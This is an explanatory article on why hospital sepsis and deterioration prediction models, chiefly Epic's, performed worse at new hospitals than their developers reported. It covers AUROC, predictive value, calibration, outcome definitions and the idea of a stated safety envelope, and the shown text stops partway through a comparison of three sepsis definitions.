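# Stating a model's safety envelope: lessons from hospital prediction models that failed external validation

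## What a validation result claims and what a safety envelope is

A hospital prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns patient data into a risk score for a defined outcome, such as sudden deterioration on the ward or sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Before a hospital relies on such a model, someone has to validate it by testing how well its scores match what happens to patients. The results can differ widely between hospitals. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured 0.63.

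Both figures can be correct. Epic's range came from three sites, with no single central estimate, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The Michigan team also defined sepsis and its onset differently, and in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Each number describes particular patients, in a particular place and period, under one definition of the outcome. A hospital that reads "0.76 to 0.83" in a product document and expects the same on its own wards has assumed that none of this matters. (The 0.63 should not stand for Epic's current product either: the second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation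 of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.)

### From patient data to an alert

The model combines data already in the electronic record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, into a score. Epic's sepsis model calculated a score every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses the threshold score at which the model raises an alert. The Michigan study counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. After an alert, a nurse or doctor decides what to do. A correct alert can get the patient antibiotics and fluids sooner, but a false one can lead to unnecessary tests and drugs. Staff who get repeated false alerts also learn to ignore the system.

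To see how researchers count the results, suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital and 50 of them develop sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model flags 30 of those 50 patients and 95 of the 950 who never develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome that it does not flag, 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the outcome, 30 of 125, or 24%. Staff at this hospital would answer about four alerts for each septic patient the model flags, and 20 septic patients would trigger no alert.

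The PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 20 in 1,000 patients at a second hospital develop sepsis, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity raises 12 true alerts and 98 false ones, and its PPV drops to 11%.

AUROC, which many papers call the c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. In the first hospital there are 47,500 ways to pair a septic patient with a non-septic one. An AUROC of 0.80 means that the septic patient has the higher score in 38,000 of those pairs, and an AUROC of 0.63 means just under 30,000. The University of Michigan article said the model correctly sorted patients "just 63% of the time", which is true of pairs but easy to misread as a statement about individual patients. AUROC also involves no threshold, so a hospital cannot use it to work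 out how many alerts its staff will face.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the outcome. If the model gave the 1,000 patients an average risk of 10%, it would predict 100 cases when only 50 occurred. Researchers express this as the ratio of observed to expected cases, which is 0.5 here and ideally 1. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Doubling every patient's predicted risk doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, which depends only on ranking, but a rule such as "act when the risk exceeds 10%" would then flag many more patients.

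### Internal and external validation

A model usually appears to perform best on the data used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed this with records of 20,207 patients from CRASH-2, a trial in trauma care. They built models of death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise, drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, and scored each model on the sample used to build it. A model built on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815. In the small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was far too high because the models had overfitted, meaning they had fitted chance patterns in the sample.

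Internal validation corrects for it. Developers set aside part of their data, or resample the data many times, to estimate how the model would perform on further patients from the same population. External validation measures the finished model's performance on patients from another place or time. Authors often call a random portion of their records that they held back an independent test set, but Collins and colleagues reject that label because both portions come from the same source.

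An external validation can test a model's reproducibility or its transportability. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* quotes the standard definitions, which come from Amy Justice and colleagues. Reproducibility is accurate prediction among new patients from the same population, and transportability is accurate prediction among patients from a different but plausibly related population. A test on next year's admissions at the hospital that built the model mostly measures reproducibility, while a test at a small regional hospital in another country measures transportability. Most real studies fall somewhere in between. Good reproducibility is weak evidence of transportability, although tests of either are called external validation.

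Authors often don't make clear what kind of transfer they tested. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to contain an external validation. Fifty described specifically what kind of transfer was being tested or why, 23 gave a vague description, and the other 17 only planned external validation for later work. Alpers and Westphal borrow a term from clinical trials, the estimand, for the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. To specify the estimand, and so make clear what an AUROC estimates, researchers have to state the prediction task, the model and the performance measure. They also have to state the patients, the clinical context and the technical requirements, which may differ between the development data and the place of use.

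### The safety envelope

A safety envelope is the set of conditions under which evidence supports relying on a model. A scope statement describes the envelope in writing, giving the outcome, population, setting, use, performance and limits of the validation result, and when it expires. A model may work well outside its envelope, but a hospital that uses it there is experimenting, because nobody has shown that it works under those conditions.

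The term comes from aviation, where engineers plot the airspeeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can fly. Embry-Riddle's *Airplane Performance Envelopes* defines the operational flight envelope as the area inside the limits of normal flight operations. These limits are based on tests. ICAO's *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017) is a training aid that the UN's civil aviation agency wrote with Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers. It states that each airplane's flight manual lists its operational limits, within which the airplane has demonstrated safe flight characteristics. Test pilots also fly somewhat beyond the limits to establish that a crew who exceed them can return within them.

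The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2020) for smaller airplanes require a manufacturer applying for certification to determine a structural design envelope, which is the range of design and operating conditions for which it will show compliance. The manufacturer may seek certification for some icing conditions and leave out others, but it must then write an operating limitation that prohibits intentional flight into the ones it left out. If it seeks approval for any icing conditions, it must also provide a way to detect those outside the approval and show that the airplane can avoid or leave them. The airplane's documents therefore prohibit intentional flight into untested icing conditions, whereas a hospital model's documents might not mention untested conditions at all.

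Automated driving has a concept similar to the safety envelope, called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of geography, weather and time of day. The standard *Road Vehicles* specifies a format for describing the domain. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect during operation when the defined conditions no longer hold, and then hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft required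 manufacturers to describe the domain by geographic limits, road type, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

The comparison with hospitals is limited in two ways. An operational design domain describes what engineers designed a system to do, whereas a safety envelope depends on what someone has tested and can be much smaller. Changes in conditions are also harder to detect in a hospital. A pilot can read airspeed off an instrument, but hospital staff learn that their patients have grown older or that the laboratory has changed its equipment only if they check.

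Clinical researchers write about a model's intended use (what decision it should inform, and whose), its target population (the patients it is for) and its applicability (whether a study's patients, measurements and outcome fit the case at hand). They rarely use the word "envelope", but the practical requirement is much the same. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a validation study has little value unless it represents the population and setting where a hospital plans to use the model.

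### Why no model is simply "validated"

Product descriptions and journal articles often call a model "validated", as though it had passed a test. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the word should be dropped. They give three reasons, each identifying something that a safety envelope has to limit.

Patient populations differ even between hospitals that apply the same admission criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres, and every model tested had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres. AUROC also depends on how varied the patients are, because similar patients tend to have similar risks, which are harder for any model to rank. When researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models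 on new data, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from more uniform patients rather than from faults in the models.

The paper gives figures for a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts across 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which performance at a new site is expected to fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to expected deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so deaths at a new hospital might be anywhere from about a quarter of the number predicted to nearly double it.

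Measurements vary as well. Scanners differ by manufacturer, clinicians order tests at different times, and some predictors depend partly on judgement. One group trained a neural network to detect hip fractures on X-rays and obtained an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched for age, sex and other patient characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched for features of the hospital process, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely above chance. The network had apparently learned a good deal about which scanner took each image. Outcome labels can be just as unreliable. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they agreed unanimously on only 52. More careful measurement at the new site may not help, because a model fitted to rough measurements can do worse on precise ones.

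Populations and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers followed its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died against a predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died against a predicted 7.6%, so the model was overstating the risk almost threefold. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem. A model's predictions can also look too high because the model succeeded, if its alerts lead doctors to treat high-risk patients and the treatment prevents the predicted events.

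Van Calster and colleagues therefore call a single external validation "only a snapshot". They also criticise declaring success once the AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8, a rule with no scientific basis, and note that calibration usually suffers more than ranking when a model moves to a new place or period. They cite rules of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. The invented hospital above had 50 septic patients, too few to support firm conclusions.

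Validation is still useful. Collins and colleagues agree that nobody can prove a model valid everywhere, but they hold that each further good result makes success at an untested site more likely. Performance does sometimes hold steady across sites. The developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with COVID-19, had data on 74,944 people from nine regions of the UK. They repeatedly built the model on eight regions and tested it on the remaining one, and the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 every time. This is good evidence for using the model in another British region with similar patients, but much weaker evidence for using it abroad.

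## How widely deployed sepsis and deterioration models performed at new hospitals

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted patient data, with a penalty that keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Its inputs include demographic, laboratory and medication data. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. When the Michigan results came out in 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

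The Michigan team tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, nearly one in five. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. The PPV was 12%, so even if staff assessed each patient only at the first alert, they would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

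The team also checked how often an alert might have changed a patient's care. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 183 did not receive timely antibiotics. These patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, are the ones an alert could most plausibly have helped. The model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each of these 183.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh traced the gap to how Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, but billing practices differ between hospitals and between services within a hospital, so two patients with the same illness might not both count as septic. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's account, Singh described the result as a model of the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized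 it. Clinicians miss some cases, and hospitals don't bill for sepsis that nobody recognized, so the patients an early warning system is supposed to find entered the development data as patients without sepsis.

Another problem was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the order raises the patient's score at 12:15. An evaluation that counts the 12:15 score gives the model credit for a suspicion the doctor already had. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of scores issued before treatment. Jenna Wiens, another Michigan researcher, suspected more broadly that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

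The Michigan team used a stricter definition, a composite of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes. A code counted only if the patient also had two signs of systemic inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. The team also removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" but objected that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and means little to a health system or its patients. Epic's range described how well the model identified sepsis that hospitals had billed for, but a hospital buying an early warning system needs to know how well it identifies sepsis that staff have not yet acted on.

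According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic also objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before turning the model on. The company called the threshold of 6 relatively low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and recommended a higher one for attending physicians and nurses.

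The threshold affects the number of false alerts, and Epic was right that hospitals should choose it to suit the staff who will respond. But Michigan Medicine had adopted a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range. The model missed two-thirds of septic patients at that setting, and raising the threshold cannot reduce the number it misses. The threshold also has no effect on the AUROC of 0.63. Epic made a better argument when it told Jercich that the model would likely have identified, in real time, the 183 patients who did not receive timely antibiotics. Whether finding them justifies flagging 38 hospitalizations for each one depends on how much work each alert creates and how much sooner treatment begins.

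The Michigan researchers also complained that performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Epic replied that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and its inputs, as well as accuracy measurements on a customer website. Both statements can be true, since outside researchers are not customers. In an editorial published with the study, physicians and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to support data scientists who can test such models locally. They warned that hospitals may be unable to do this for more complex models. In that case, they said, developers would have to publish the model's performance, its variables and the settings in which they obtained the results, or provide code and data on request.

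### The same model at other hospitals

Because one hospital system might be unusual, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, according to hospital-level figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers. All nine values were below Epic's range.

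University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of encounters), and 0.72 at the two with the least (4.0% and 4.8%). The pattern was much weaker in between. One hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60. Nine hospitals are too few to show which patient characteristic matters most, and a hospital could not predict its own result from its sepsis rate alone. The researchers suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. If so, the large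 academic centres that most often publish validations may be among the places where the model performs worse.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on patients at an earlier stage of care. Two public hospitals in Houston had turned on the alert in December 2022 at the recommended threshold of 6, and the researchers examined 145,885 adult emergency visits from 2023. They counted a patient as septic if a standard organ failure score rose by at least two points and staff had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics.

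The alert appeared in 7,183 visits. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, for a PPV of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%. Over the entire hospital stay, the PPV was 31.4% and the sensitivity 41.5%. The difference comes from 1,703 visits in which the patient had both an alert and sepsis, but the sepsis did not begin in the six hours after the alert. The six-hour analysis counted these alerts as false and left the patients out of the septic group. With those patients included, the model gave a warning in the six hours before onset for 550 of 5,433 septic patients, or about 10%.

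The median warning time was zero minutes. Among septic patients who had an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The model may not have caused all of the delay, because the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart. The paper also gives two incompatible counts of the alerts in the six hours before onset, 550 and 1,126, so its timing results are less reliable than its totals. Still, alerts that so often arrive at or after onset give staff little time to act.

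The researchers compared the model with a simulated random alert, which had a sensitivity of 1.27% and a PPV of 0.41%. The model was therefore far better than chance at identifying septic patients, but the researchers described its advantage as marginal, partly because the random alert had a similar specificity and negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alert who do not develop the outcome). Both measures are high for almost any alert that rarely fires and targets a rare condition, so they are of little use in this comparison.

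Ostermayer and colleagues thought differences in patient population probably explained much of the model's poor performance. Most of their patients were Hispanic or Black and from poorer households, unlike the patients Epic had probably used to develop the model. They may be right, but they reported no comparison of the model's accuracy between racial groups, and the rate of sepsis did not differ significantly between those groups. The study's definition of sepsis also differed from Epic's, which is at least as plausible a cause. The alert was live during the study, so it could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient count as septic, or to treat a patient early enough to prevent organ failure. These effects would bias the results in opposite directions.

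More recent results for the first version are mixed. Four health systems that replaced it with the second version kept the first running silently between 2023 and 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these systems, with the highest value slightly above Epic's original range. However, at thresholds that gave a sensitivity of 60%, its PPV was only 7% to 14%. The study included people seen only in the emergency department as well as inpatients, and this more varied mix probably explains some of the improvement over Michigan's AUROC of 0.63.

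### Epic's other prediction tools

Patel and colleagues investigated whether the sepsis model was an exception among Epic's products. They searched for external validations published between January 2018 and August 2025 and found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The number of sites is 34 in their abstract but 40 in their results section. For the five tools with more than one study, they pooled the AUROCs and compared the averages with Epic's own figures.

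| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% confidence interval) | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) |
| Sepsis Model, mainly version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) |
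| Patient no-show | 2 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.77 (no interval) |

The Deterioration Index did about as well as Epic had reported. Patel and colleagues concluded that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools fell below Epic's intervals. The gap is large for sepsis and end-of-life care. The evidence of a shortfall is weak for readmission, because the two intervals touch at 0.73 when rounded to two decimals and Epic's figure comes from a single site. The no-show tool also did much worse than Epic's figure, but Epic gave no interval for it, so the researchers could not make the same comparison.

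The sepsis average draws on a narrow set of hospitals. Nine of the 11 sites belong to the network that Lyons studied, and the other two are groups of patients at the University of Michigan. Patel and colleagues included only papers that reported an AUROC, which excluded the Houston study. They also warned that hospitals may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, which would make the pooled averages too high.

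Heterogeneity was at least 93% for all five tools, meaning that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies. The interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes the uncertainty in the average, so it is not a forecast for any one hospital. Individual hospitals in the sepsis pool ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the prediction interval for a new hospital would be wider than the interval in the table.

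Some of the variation came from using a tool on patients with a narrow range of risk. The readmission model had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76 at three Duke hospitals, but 0.51 among 467 patients receiving antibiotics by infusion after leaving hospital. The End-of-Life Care Index had an AUROC of 0.82 among adults aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States, and 0.73 and 0.71 in two groups of cancer patients.

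The same threshold could also perform very differently in different groups of patients. At an End-of-Life score of 45, sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among the older adults. Two Michigan studies of the sepsis model found similar AUROCs, 0.63 and 0.62, but at a threshold of 6 the PPV was 12% in the first, where 6.6% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, and 8% in the second, where 4.9% did. A hospital therefore cannot predict from a vendor's recommended threshold what share of its alerts will be correct.

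Epic responded that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, its spokesperson said that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own data, that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems, and that Epic already advised customers to validate models locally. This is a fair description of the newer product, but by Epic's count, more than 100 organizations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, and the older results still applied to them.

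### The Deterioration Index against simpler scores

Epic's Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a patient will die, need resuscitation or move to intensive care, and it updates every 15 minutes. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic has not publicly shared the details of the model's structure or training. The pooled AUROC of 0.79 was close to Epic's 0.80, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients, to 0.85.

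*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic Deterioration Index on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. Patients counted as deteriorating if they died on a ward or moved directly from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The AUROC was 0.808 overall and ranged from 0.727 to 0.856 between hospitals.

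The hospital with the lowest result had the oldest patients, with a median age of 73, and the highest rates of death and transfer to intensive care. The hospital with the highest result had the lowest rate of transfer. Four of the five other scores in the study also had their lowest AUROC at the first hospital, and all five had their highest at the second. Because six scores built in different ways followed a similar pattern, differences between the hospitals' patients are a more likely explanation than a fault in any one score.

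The researchers compared the Deterioration Index with two other proprietary scores, the Rothman Index and eCART, and with three public ones. The public scores included the Royal College of Physicians' National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can calculate by hand. To make the alerts comparable, the researchers set each score's high-risk threshold to give about the same specificity as a NEWS threshold of 7.

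| Score | AUROC | PPV of each high-risk score | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorating patients flagged | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 23.3% | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 15.8% | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 19.1% | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 16.6% | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 14.5% | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
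| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.757 | 16.9% | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

The Deterioration Index had the lowest PPV of the six. It alerted on fewer admissions than NEWS, but flagged fewer of the patients who deteriorated and gave much less warning. At a lower threshold, set to match the sensitivity of a NEWS score of 5, it gave as much warning as NEWS, a median of 31 hours. But it alerted on 33.5% of admissions and flagged 82.0% of deteriorating patients, while NEWS alerted on 31.8% and flagged 84.2%. A hospital that had validated only the Deterioration Index would have seen an AUROC close to Epic's figure and might have been satisfied, without learning that NEWS, which is free, did slightly better.

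The ranking warrants some caution. Two of the researchers helped to develop eCART, and the paper lists an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for it. These ties cast more doubt on eCART's first place than on the comparison between NEWS and the Deterioration Index. Hospital staff could also see the Deterioration Index during the study, whereas the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards. If staff prevented a deterioration in response to the index, its warning would have counted as a false alarm. The results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

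Other studies ranked the models differently. The Deterioration Index appeared to outperform NEWS at the University of Michigan and at Vanderbilt. Edelson and colleagues point out that the Vanderbilt study counted calls to a rapid response team as deterioration. Staff who see a high Deterioration Index may call the team because of it, and the study would then record a correct prediction. The way researchers count scores also affects the results. Edelson's group repeatedly drew one score at random from each admission, while the other studies used every score and obtained lower AUROCs for all the models. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) found that the index had only a modest ability to predict deterioration at the University of Minnesota, and that this ability varied with the level of counting and between demographic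 groups.

A model with a good AUROC can also miss most patients who deteriorate. In a Michigan study of 392 patients with COVID-19, the AUROC was 0.79. At a threshold of 69, the PPV was 74%, but the sensitivity was 39%. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* concludes that the index could identify small groups at high or low risk, but that its low sensitivity limited its use as an early warning system.

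### Models that kept their performance

Duke Health's Sepsis Watch performed much better in a new setting. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Duke is an academic centre, so the study tested whether the model would transfer to a different type of hospital. The AUROC was high at all four sites and varied little, from 0.906 to 0.960.

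One likely reason is that Duke's team had trained the model on a clinical definition of sepsis, which required signs of inflammation, a blood culture order and evidence of organ failure, so its labels did not depend on billing habits. The emergency department setting probably helped too, since many patients there are plainly not septic. Duke researchers also took part in the validation, so it was not fully independent.

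Even with an AUROC above 0.9, most alerts can still be false because sepsis is uncommon among emergency patients. The researchers also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. It was only 0.177 to 0.252, so about three-quarters or more of the alerts would be false when averaged this way.

Epic's sepsis model and Sepsis Watch may both be unusual cases. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) looked for the typical result across 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) included a validation at a geographically separate hospital. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average in the new data. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Individual changes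 ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

By this standard, the sepsis model's loss at Michigan of at least 0.13, measured from the bottom of Epic's range, was far larger than normal. A hospital adopting a new intensive-care model should expect some loss, but usually a smaller one. The average loss of 0.037 is a poor guide to the risk of a severe loss, because the researchers used a statistical method that gives extreme results less weight. In about half of the studies, the loss was larger than 0.05.

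The review may also understate the problem. Developers who plan to test a model elsewhere may take more care to build one that transfers, so models from the 488 studies without an external validation could lose even more performance at new hospitals. Of the studies with an external validation, 83.3% used one or both of two public American databases, eICU and MIMIC, and MIMIC covers only one hospital. A model that transfers between these databases has passed a much narrower test than "external validation" suggests, particularly for a hospital outside the United States.

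AUROC can also hide a practical failure. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which the models' AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organizers also scored each model's usefulness, giving credit for predictions made from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after. On that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

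The review found no evidence that models predicting death lost less performance at new hospitals than models predicting other outcomes. Death is much easier to define and record than sepsis or kidney injury, so models that predict it should have lost less if unreliable labels were the main cause of the losses. The estimate was imprecise, but it suggests that reliable labels do not prevent losses caused by differences in patients and care.

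### Sorting the shortfalls by cause

Few of these studies changed one condition while holding the others fixed, so most causes in the table are the best available explanations, not measured effects. Some shortfalls have more than one cause. Unlike the other causes, the threshold cannot explain a low AUROC, though it can explain a low PPV or a low sensitivity.

| Cause | Shortfall | Evidence for the cause |
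|---|---|---|
| Label | The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. | Epic identified cases by billing codes. Michigan also required clinical evidence. |
| Timing | The same fall at Michigan; a median warning of zero minutes in Houston. | Epic dated onset to the clinician's action and used antibiotics as a predictor. In Houston, the alert also waited for someone to open the chart. |
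| Patients | The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, and the Deterioration Index's from 0.727 to 0.856 across seven. | The sepsis model did worse where patients were sicker. At Yale, other scores rose and fell at the same hospitals as the Deterioration Index. |
| Threshold | At Michigan, 18% of hospitalizations had an alert, with a PPV of 12%. The End-of-Life index's sensitivity was 63% in one group and 23% in another at the same score. | Epic itself called Michigan's threshold low. The End-of-Life comparison held the threshold fixed, so its difference also reflects the patients. |
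| Time | None that these studies can separate from other causes. | Changes in patients and care since development may have contributed, but the studies did not compare the same hospital under the same definition in two periods. |

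## Stating what is predicted, when, and what is counted

Some of the spread between hospitals came from differences in their patients, but results can vary just as widely when the model and the patients stay the same. Anyone who evaluates a sepsis model has to define sepsis, decide which scores came early enough to be useful, and choose whether to count hospital stays or individual scores. In the studies below, each of these choices changed the AUROC by more than 0.037, the average drop when intensive-care models were used at a new hospital.

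### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes sepsis, and experts have revised its criteria several times, as the systematic review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* notes. Researchers apply a rule to the electronic record to determine which patients count as septic and when their sepsis began, which they call time zero.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three such rules to the same patients. They studied the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system that had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters. The model scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores, so alerts could not influence care.

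The first rule, SEP-1, comes from a quality measure that American hospitals report to the federal government. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* gives its criteria for severe sepsis: a documented suspicion of infection, at least two signs of systemic inflammation, and acute organ dysfunction, all within six hours. Dutta's team used a version that a computer can apply to the record. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, requires a suspected infection, which researchers infer from cultures and antibiotics, and a rise of at least two points in an organ failure score. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event also requires cultures, antibiotics and organ dysfunction, but the antibiotic treatment must be sustained, which should exclude many patients whose doctors suspected an infection and then ruled it out.

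| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Hospital quality reporting | Research and model development | Public health surveillance |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 5.8 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Encounters with sepsis | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
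| Median warning at that threshold | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model was the same in all three columns, so 0.94 probably reflects an easier task. A later time zero gives the model more measurements to use, and the AUROC was highest under the definition with the latest time zero and lowest under the one with the earliest. SEP-1 also depends heavily on abnormal vital signs and laboratory results, which are among the model's inputs. Three definitions are too few to separate these two explanations.

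The definition under which the model performs best depends on the measure. The paper's abstract describes performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of the PPV and the area under the precision-recall curve but not of the AUROC. Sepsis-3 had an advantage on those two measures because more patients met it. Random guessing gives a precision-recall area equal to the share of encounters with sepsis. The model's area was about 13 times that baseline under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under the Adult Sepsis Event.

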